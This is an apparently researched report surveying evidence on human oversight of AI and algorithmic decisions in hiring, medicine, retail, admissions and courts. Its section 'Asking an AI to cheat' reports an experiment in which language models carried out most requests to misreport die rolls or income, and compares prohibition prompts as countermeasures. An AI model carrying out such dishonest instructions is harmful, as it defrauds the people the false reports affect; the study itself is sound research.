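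Dell'Acqua assumes in his model that effort always reveals the truth. He says this keeps the mathematics simple, and that the tension would remain if effort only improved accuracy. But the assumption makes human checking look very valuable. If the recruiter is often wrong even when she tries, her effort adds much less, and a better AI is more likely to be worth having.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelance platform and paid them their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They believed they were screening applicants for a client of a consultancy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, based only on whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested the respondents' mathematics.

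He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always. He told them how accurate it was. They first judged four applications without AI and eight with it, learning each time whether they had been right, and then 32 more without feedback. The main results cover only these 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

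| AI | AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Worse | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost perfect | over 99% | 85% | 19 |

The recruiters with the worse AI were about one percentage point more accurate than those with the better AI, but this difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.5, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about half the time). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point measure that gave more credit for correct decisions made with confidence. On this measure, the recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls. His claim that worse AI led to more accurate decisions therefore rests on a borderline result.

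The evidence about time is stronger. Recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better AI, who took about as long as those with no AI. So the worse AI seems to have made people more careful than usual, and there is little sign that the better AI made them less careful. Recruiters with the better AI were also slightly more accurate than those with no AI, though this difference was not significant either. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that incorrectly says they made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, as well as worse decisions than those with low-quality AI.

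Collins also points out that the two groups' AIs were described differently. The better one was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the percentages did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the results on time and effort are more likely to.

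Collins concludes instead from the experiment that the recruiters should have left this task to the AI. The better AI alone was right 85 per cent of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74 per cent of the time. In every 100 applications, they introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected, so they clearly failed the condition for fewer errors. Even the recruiters with the almost perfect AI rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations, although they knew that it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Collins is right about this narrow task, but he would be wrong to extend the conclusion to all hiring, where managers care about more than mathematics and may know things that are not in the file.

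### Results across many experiments

A person working with an AI often does worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

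On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when people chose between fixed options, as reviewers do (g = −0.27). Comparing with the better of the two is a little strict, because an employer does not always know beforehand whether its staff or its AI will do better.

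The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, combining them beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
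| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. A human reviewer is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy where the AI outperforms the staff, and employers often buy an AI for that better performance.

The results varied widely around the average, and about 98 per cent of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which raised the possibility that people and AI were getting better at working together.

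A newer analysis by the same researchers makes this less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, which hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The loss looks bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the studies are different, so this isn't evidence that the problem is growing. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could show whether there was a loss, because most of the experiments had not measured the AI alone.

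In 2024, the researchers found that showing people the AI's explanations made no significant difference, but in the newer studies, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Human-AI combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. These are correlations between studies, so other features of the experiments could explain them. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They call for larger independent audits, and the exact figures should be treated with some caution until those are done.

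### From experiments to managers at work

These experiments give good evidence that a recommendation can change a person's decision, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. They are much weaker evidence of how often managers would follow an AI in their own jobs. For example, the same biased AI might sway 5 per cent of decisions in one firm and 40 per cent in another, depending on how closely matched the candidates are and what the manager has at stake.

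These experiments were short, so their results may not apply to managers who use a tool for a long time. The professionals in Italy and Germany made 12 choices and the Washington participants made four. Dell'Acqua found little change in accuracy between the first and second half of the 32 main applications in his experiment, but participants did all of this in about an hour of paid work. A manager who uses a tool for a year could learn where it fails, or could stop looking at the files after 500 recommendations without an obvious mistake.

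Participants in these experiments also had only the information on the screen, most of which the AI had used too. A hiring manager who can phone a referee or talk to the applicant may do better.

Other conditions at work could make review worse. Nobody in these experiments had a boss who would blame them for a bad override, or a daily target for files cleared. The interviewed professionals' loyalty to their employers suggests that such pressure could matter a lot. The experiments also can't settle which of these conditions has the stronger effect in practice. Danish recruitment records suggest the opposite of what the two experiments on biased hiring tools found.

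Most of these results also give all errors equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people who lower average accuracy may still be worth including when they prevent rare errors with extremely serious consequences.

An employer can still copy the method by comparing the accuracy of its reviewers alone, the AI alone and the two together on a few hundred past cases with reliable outcomes. Most firms that promise human review probably know the AI's accuracy at best, and without the other two figures they cannot tell whether the review helps.

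## Laboratory experiments on ways to improve review

Most proposed remedies try to make reviewers more careful, which can raise false overrides along with detection. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example requires its reviewer to write down her reasons, and this raises her detection rate from 50 to 60 per cent and her false override rate from 5 to 6 per cent. In 10,000 claims, she corrects 80 more errors but introduces 92 more. An experimenter who measured only how often she resisted wrong advice would miss the added errors and report an improvement.

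*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts reliance as appropriate only when people both follow helpful advice and reject unhelpful advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly counts "corrective" and "detrimental" overrides separately. Several of the best recent trials report only overall accuracy, so readers can't tell whether people changed how often they followed helpful advice or how often they rejected unhelpful advice. Most of these trials also tested doctors on written cases with known diagnoses. Doctors have years of practice at diagnosis, so a manager who screens applicants twice a year may respond differently.

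### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer may find it hard to form her own. If she records her view first, she can compare it with the AI's answer. Without that record, the employer can't tell whether a reviewer who agreed with a wrong recommendation followed the AI or made the same mistake by herself.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the order of opinions matters, using 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion on a case before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. The AI then wrote a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when the clinician did, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians with their usual resources. In a trial of this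 size, a three-point gap does not show that clinicians do worse by going first, but it does not support the idea that they do better.

One possible reason is that the AI's answers were no longer independent of the clinician's. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later check of 58 cases. When the AI answered second, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first. The researchers had instructed it to reason independently. An employer that wants two separate opinions should therefore keep the reviewer's answer out of the AI's input, as Berger and colleagues' proposed method would require.

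Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. The method also takes a lot of time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task herself. The graduate scheme with 2,000 applications would again need at least 100 hours of reading, which it presumably bought the AI to avoid.

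### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer check the AI's reasoning against what she knows. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference on average in earlier experiments. Most of those experiments predate language models, which can set out an argument in ordinary prose.

Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one scan, and had them type in a diagnosis. A control group worked without AI, and the others got GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The table shows how often they gave the same diagnosis as the AI. It gives ranges because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

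| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right, but the table only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted a larger share of the correct advice than those who saw only the diagnosis, but they were not noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice. They also received more correct advice, because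 asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate.

To separate these effects, the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. But that test discards the cases where the format could matter most, and there was still an advantage in a different analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right. Some of the 7.2 points may therefore come from the explanation itself, but an employer can't count on all of it. The AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists, with or without explanations.

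The list of five diagnoses was the most harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so people stop considering what isn't on it. A hiring tool that shows five ranked candidates might have the same effect on a manager, though the study didn't test this.

Explanations take time to read. The step-by-step version averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. Explanations can also be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons are not what produced the answer. *Who Does What?* (2026) warns that people who mistake such an explanation for a faithful one may become more attached to a wrong prediction. Gaube and colleagues write that explanations, together with information about uncertainty, "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight.

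### Showing how doubtful the advice is

Reviewers with limited time want to know which recommendations to distrust. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which showing a model's confidence brought people's trust in it closer to its actual accuracy. Better-placed trust is useful only if decisions also improve, and a newer trial measured whether they do.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians who had taken AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating coloured red, amber or green, which averaged the ratings of three models from different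 developers. Blinded reviewers scored diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher in the group that saw this added information (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is good evidence that warnings can help, but the interval is wide enough that the effect could be small or large. The published summary does not report results separately for sound and faulty advice, so some physicians may have rejected good recommendations. The physicians also saw two warnings at once, so it is unclear which of them worked.

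The biggest doubt is whether the warnings would be as useful where errors are rarer. Suppose a warning light flags 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of correct ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in this trial, 89 per cent of the warnings are justified. At the insurer, where 8 per cent are wrong, the light would flag 640 wrong recommendations and 920 correct ones in every 10,000. A reviewer who overrode every flagged claim would add more errors than she removed. She would do better to treat the light as a reason to open the file, since flagged claims are about five times as likely to be wrong as the average claim. Having three more models assess each case also costs money, and they might all make the same mistake as the first.

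### Pauses and written reasons

Some designers deliberately slow the reviewer down with what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. These come from aviation and medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a quick judgement. In an office, the software might hide the AI's answer for 30 seconds, or require the reviewer to write why the recommendation could be wrong before continuing.

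Forcing people to think became a popular idea among AI researchers in 2021, when Buçinca and colleagues found in an experiment that it reduced overreliance on AI more than ordinary explanations did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. *First Impressions* cites a later study on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

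Other results go the opposite way. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and research on "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop responding to warnings because they see so many. A pause that helps when someone sees it ten times in a laboratory may do nothing when they see it 200 times a week.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of error the AI was prone to, or to concentrate on borderline cases. These small design workshops did not measure whether the preferred methods caught more errors.

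Asking for written reasons only after an override also creates a small penalty for disagreeing, because reviewers can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it. This would probably lower both false and justified overrides. An employer can avoid the problem by asking for reasons on a random sample of accepted and overridden recommendations. Asking for them on all of the insurer's 10,000 claims would take 167 hours, even at one extra minute per claim.

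### Training and feedback

Training on cases where the AI is known to be wrong should teach reviewers what its errors look like. The available evidence comes from a more general course and shows how vulnerable reviewers can remain afterward. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six ChatGPT recommendations.

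Physicians who received the faulty advice scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, and 18 points lower on choosing the right leading diagnosis. Both figures are averages over all six cases, three of which came with sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the other three, the loss in those cases was about 28 points on the reasoning score. Using the AI was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

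The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage or had no effect. An employer can conclude only that 20 hours of teaching doesn't make a reviewer safe. The traffic-light trial adds a little evidence that training isn't enough, because its physicians had also taken AI training and still did better with the warnings.

Feedback on past decisions could work in a similar way, by showing a reviewer where she tends to go wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed HR and banking professionals, who asked for such feedback. But no trial discussed here compares reviewers who got feedback with reviewers who didn't. Dell'Acqua gave all his recruiters feedback during practice, so his results can't show its effect.

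Measuring an individual reviewer's detection rate also takes many test cases. If she catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 30 to 70 per cent, so showing her the ten errors she missed may be more useful than telling her she scored 50 per cent.

### Responsibility and pay

Many firms tell staff that they remain fully responsible for decisions made with AI, expecting people to check more carefully when they will answer for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this on physicians in China who received advice from GPT-5.2. The 96 physicians in the main analysis each diagnosed ten written cases, then saw the AI's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

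The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24. A control group received no special arrangement. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The last group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", saw reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

| Arrangement | Final accuracy | Difference from control |
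|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (p = 0.93) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (p = 0.07) |
| Reminder on disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 points (p = 0.004) |

Telling physicians they were fully responsible had no detectable effect. Sharing the responsibility may have made them less accurate, and it clearly widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Liu and Wu suspect that people relax when someone else shares the blame, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

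The group with equal responsibility and the group with reminders revised their diagnoses about equally often, and both did so more often than the control group. But one group's final accuracy was 22 points higher than the other's. An employer that judged these arrangements by how often people revised their diagnoses would have missed this difference.

The gain of 12.5 points is the largest from any of the remedies described here, but with 24 physicians per group the true effect could be as small as 4 points. Other groups also saw prompts before confirming a diagnosis, so the wording of the reminders may have mattered as well as their timing. The physicians faced no real patients or lawsuits, so the null result for full responsibility is weaker evidence about workplaces where people can lose their jobs. Liu and Wu acknowledge that reminders might also lose their effect with repetition. A reminder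 triggered by disagreement can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

Paying people for accuracy also gives them a reason to check. Dell'Acqua and the Joint Research Centre both paid all their participants for good choices, so their experiments don't measure the effect of the payment. A bonus can make a reviewer try harder without helping her judge when to trust the AI.

### Asking an AI to cheat

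All these remedies depend on the manager wanting the right answer, but sometimes a manager would rather have a profitable one. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people cheat more when they can have a machine do it for them.

In the main task, each participant privately watched ten rolls of a die and received one US cent per point reported, so reporting a six after rolling a two earned four extra cents. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

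| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine an exact rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages among those who did. People using the dial can ask for profit and leave the method to the machine, without spelling out the lie as they would have to in an exact rule ("if the die shows two, report six"). A manager who tells a claims system to minimise payouts is in the same position, because he never has to write "deny valid claims".

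The dial had seven settings, which allowed more ways to cheat a little than a choice between honesty and lying would, so the 15 per cent may look worse than it is. But the differences remained when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead. The sums were also tiny, and cheating a research budget out of cents differs from defrauding a customer. However, the researchers note that the die task has predicted some real misconduct, such as fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

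Köbis and colleagues then let people write their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In this die task and a second task about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60 per cent of such requests in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. A dishonest manager who replaces an assistant with an AI system may therefore be removing someone who would have refused to cheat.

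The researchers tried three warnings on the models. One was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. Another described misreporting the die roll as dishonest. The third was a prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each warning either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

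The prohibition at the end of the request worked best in both tasks, though it usually did not eliminate cheating. In the tax task, the task-specific reminder in the standing instructions had no significant effect. Employers can easily write a general statement of values once, but to write a prohibition they must foresee the particular form of cheating. The software also has to add the prohibition automatically, because a manager who wants to cheat will not type it.

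The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They are old now, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. A deployer also cannot assume that a newer model is easier to restrain, because GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings.

### Codes of ethics

Employers also give written principles to people. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined joining a company and chose what they would do in 11 situations, such as discovering a colleague's misconduct or deciding how much user data to collect. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards,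 while the others read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. In one situation, modelled on Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, participants decided whether to build software that evades an emissions test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to build the software, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

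With groups this small, the experiment would usually have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. The control group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the comparison shows what a code adds to such a general statement. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices with a code, and others that found no significant effect. Their study was a conceptual replication of an experiment on business students that had found no significant effect. In the university's announcement (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill still called a robust, current code an admirable thing for the ACM to maintain.

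A news story may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate afterwards would have built the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow such news may be more careful anyway, so this doesn't prove that telling staff about scandals works. The idea is easy to test, though, and it fits the finding that language models responded better to a specific prohibition than to general principles.

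### The remedies ranked by evidence

This order reflects how well the experiments support each remedy, which is different from how large its effect might be:

1. Exact instructions to the AI instead of an open-ended profit goal. Two large randomised experiments agree, and the difference is huge, although the stakes were a few cents.
2. Task-specific prohibitions in each request. They worked on several models and in two tasks, but all the models are old.
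3. Warnings on doubtful recommendations. One randomised trial with professionals supports them, at an unusually high error rate.
4. Reminders when the reviewer and the AI disagree. The measured gain is larger than for warnings, but it comes from smaller groups.
5. Step-by-step explanations. Part of their apparent benefit came from a more accurate AI.
6. Forced pauses and written reasons. Some experiments found less overreliance and others found more.
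7. Recording one's own judgement first. The direct comparison of the two orders shows no advantage.
8. Training with known-wrong cases, feedback and pay for accuracy. None of these trials isolates their effects, so they could turn out to belong much higher.

In the trials described here, researchers detected no benefit from codes of ethics or blanket statements of responsibility, so neither belongs on the list of ways to improve review yet.

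## Field and natural experiments on people who can override an algorithm

When a firm buys a hiring test and lets its managers override it, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the test and the overrides. Suppose new staff stayed for 100 days on average before the change and 125 after it, but would have stayed for 135 had the managers followed the test strictly. The test added 35 days and the overrides removed ten, but the firm may credit the whole improvement to the combination of test and human judgement. To measure the effect of the overrides, the firm needs a group of managers who have the test but can't override it, or at least managers who override it to different degrees.

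In a field experiment, researchers assign such conditions at random inside a working organisation. In a natural experiment, they use a change someone else made, such as a tool that reached some offices before others. Either way, the decisions have real consequences, and the people making them have bosses, workloads and information from outside the file. But researchers can rarely tell whether a single override was right, so they mostly compare groups of decisions.

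### Managers who hired against a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. The firms began giving applicants an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and a supplier's algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

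The test reached different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it while adjusting for location and hiring date. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer, and the share who lasted at least six months rose by 6 percentage points. These figures combine the benefit of the test with the effect of any overrides managers made.

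The researchers studied the overrides separately by counting an "exception" each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She has made four exceptions, because she passed over four greens for the yellow. The maximum is 16, because if she had hired both reds, she would have passed over eight better-rated applicants for each. Her exception rate is therefore 4/16, or 25 per cent. The researchers divided by the maximum so that a manager wouldn't appear to defy the ratings just because few greens applied. The average rate in the 15 firms was 22 per cent.

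Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If managers made exceptions mainly because they knew something the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer. The result is more consistent with bias or overconfidence. The managers also do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, since the researchers found no evidence that exceptions raised output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

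This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give. The researchers could see who was hired but not who had received an offer, so a manager would appear to have made an exception if she hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had turned her down. If green applicants avoid an unpleasant workplace and the yellow applicants who take the jobs soon leave, exceptions will be correlated with short stays even though no manager judged badly. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location, but a manager could still have made exceptions because the green applicants in her own pool were weak.

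NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary of the research, slightly overstates the evidence when it concludes that relying on test scores identifies longer-staying workers better than letting managers use their discretion. The research compared managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, and none of the firms required anyone to follow the test strictly. Some of the exceptions may have been good decisions that a ban would have prevented.

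Hoffman and colleagues mention limiting the number of exceptions as a compromise. Pokharel and colleagues model this kind of override budget, and in their model the best time to use an override depends on how the gains from overriding vary. A manager should save her overrides for rare cases if a few would help enormously and most only a little, but use them early if the gains are all fairly similar. A cap therefore works best with managers who can recognise an exceptional case, and the results from the 15 firms give some reason to doubt that many can.

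### Merchants who overrode a retail tool

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, they report that overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions. But the merchants did better than the tool on products in the growth stage of their life cycle, and worse on mature and declining ones.

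One plausible explanation is that a tool learns from past sales, and a growing product has few of them. A merchant may know that a new car model is selling well and will soon need parts. For a ten-year-old model, the tool has years of sales data, and the merchant may have little to add beyond a hunch.

The retailer could therefore draw the wrong lesson from the average. Suppose overrides earn an extra £10 on each of 200 growing products and lose £5 on each of 800 others, for a net loss of £2,000. Banning all overrides would save that £2,000, but allowing them only on growing products would save it and earn another £2,000. An employer that records overrides could check for a similar split between, say, new and established job roles.

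Rare but serious errors also matter. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Any merchant would have noticed these prices, but a minimum and maximum price in the software would also have stopped them, without letting merchants change thousands of sensible prices.

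### Recruiters who saw the results of an AI interview

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested how AI interviews affected who reached the final round on the hiring platform micro1. Some recruiters received a report on a 30–40 minute interview in which an AI asked each applicant about the skills for the job, with follow-up questions and a short coding task. The report rated each skill on a four-point scale, which gave these recruiters much more information than the rating Hoffman's managers received. Recruiters without the report saw a résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists from both groups without knowing which group they came from.

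| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Four technical jobs | One junior engineering job |
| What varied at random | Whether the recruiter saw the AI report | Whether the applicant had to take the AI interview |
| People in the experiment | 1,108 who had finished the interview | 34,493 applicants |
| Finalists | 140 | 70 |
| Passed, with AI interview information | 46% | 54% |
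| Passed, from résumés alone | 29% | 34% |
| Difference (standard error) | 17.5 points (8.5) | 20 points (11.8) |

The table counts finalists who missed the final interview as failures. The first experiment is the clearer test because everyone had taken the AI interview and only the recruiter's information differed, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. In the second, 19 of 35 finalists passed compared with 12 of 35, and chance alone would produce a gap that big about 15 per cent of the time. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics made both estimates larger, but the samples are small.

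The report probably helped because the résumés were a poor guide to applicants' skills. In the second experiment, about 21 per cent of the people who finished the interview had claimed a required skill for which the AI gave them its lowest rating. An independent developer who checked 60 transcripts agreed with the AI on 96 per cent of the skills. In the first experiment, recruiters who had the report chose finalists with lower résumé scores but better demonstrated skills. They were willing to go against one algorithm's score when they had better evidence, although that evidence came from another algorithm.

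The researchers did not test what would happen if the AI chose the finalists by itself, so the recruiters' choices may have been better or worse than simply inviting the top scorers. The results are compatible with the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in laboratory studies, where people with AI usually outperformed people alone but often did worse than the AI alone.

Another reason for caution is that the outcome was passing an interview, and Aka and colleagues have no data on how the finalists performed at work. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, which developed the AI interviewer. In the first experiment, one recruiter apparently reviewed all 266 applicants in the résumé-only group for one job, so part of the difference could come from the recruiters rather than the reports. The jobs were junior technical ones, where the researchers expect the reports to help most. Evidence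 on other work would have to come from trials such as Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in which a similar AI agent interviewed applicants for customer-service jobs.

The second experiment also shows how an AI tool can decide cases that are formally still open to human review. Only a quarter of the applicants the platform invited to the AI interview finished it. The other 19,133 remained in the pool, and recruiters could have shortlisted any of them, but in practice did not consider them.

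Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. Aka and colleagues also cite a trial by Avery and colleagues (2026) with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring an AI-assessed interview in that trial reduced the share who continued by about 53 per cent, especially among women and the most qualified applicants. A bias audit that covers only people who finished the interview would miss this effect, so an employer should calculate its impact ratios from everyone who applied.

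The researchers estimate that the AI interview also took about 53 hours of applicants' time for every hour it saved a recruiter.

### Admissions officers who saw one of two scores

If two equally good models would rate the same person differently, it seems unfair for her future to depend on which one the organisation bought. A reviewer could protect her by considering more than the score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether reviewers did this at a highly selective US university.

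The researchers trained two models to predict admission from past applications, one using a single year of data and the other using two. The models were about equally accurate. Each scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed by one to several points for 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Neither model was clearly better, so the researchers were not knowingly showing officers a worse score, which would have been unethical.

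When the models disagreed, applicants had a 4.4 per cent chance of admission if officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent if they saw the lower one. This difference was not statistically significant and did not grow consistently when the scores were further apart. The researchers also found no sign of an effect among applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model.

The experiment rules out an effect of much more than one percentage point. Because so few people got in, one point would still raise a typical applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment is therefore good evidence against swings as large as those Wilson and colleagues found in their laboratory study of résumé screening, but weaker evidence that the choice of model made no difference to applicants.

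The officers had several reasons not to follow the score. The university presented it as a rough signal for directing their attention, with no cut-off, and they also read essays and recommendation letters. They were experienced, and the university expected them to use their judgement. Wilson's participants were mostly inexperienced and saw explicit recommendations. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so an employer can't assume that calling a score "a rough signal" will produce the same independence on its own.

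The officers' independence from the score also does not show that they exercised good oversight. The experiment would have given the same result whether they weighed the score carefully and discounted small differences or hardly looked at it. Since neither score was a known error, the experiment could not measure how well the officers caught errors. A reviewer who ignored every score would pass this test but lose any useful information the scores contained.

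### Judges who could depart from a risk score

Courts have used algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and judges usually decide what to do with the estimate. Lee and colleagues summarise three studies of this arrangement, and the studies found quite different effects.

In a randomised trial of a pretrial risk assessment, Imai and colleagues (2023) found that the assessment had little overall effect on judicial decisions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that such a trial can predict what would happen if the court used the assessment in every case. The trial involved one judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat similar cases alike may ignore information that is missing from half of them.

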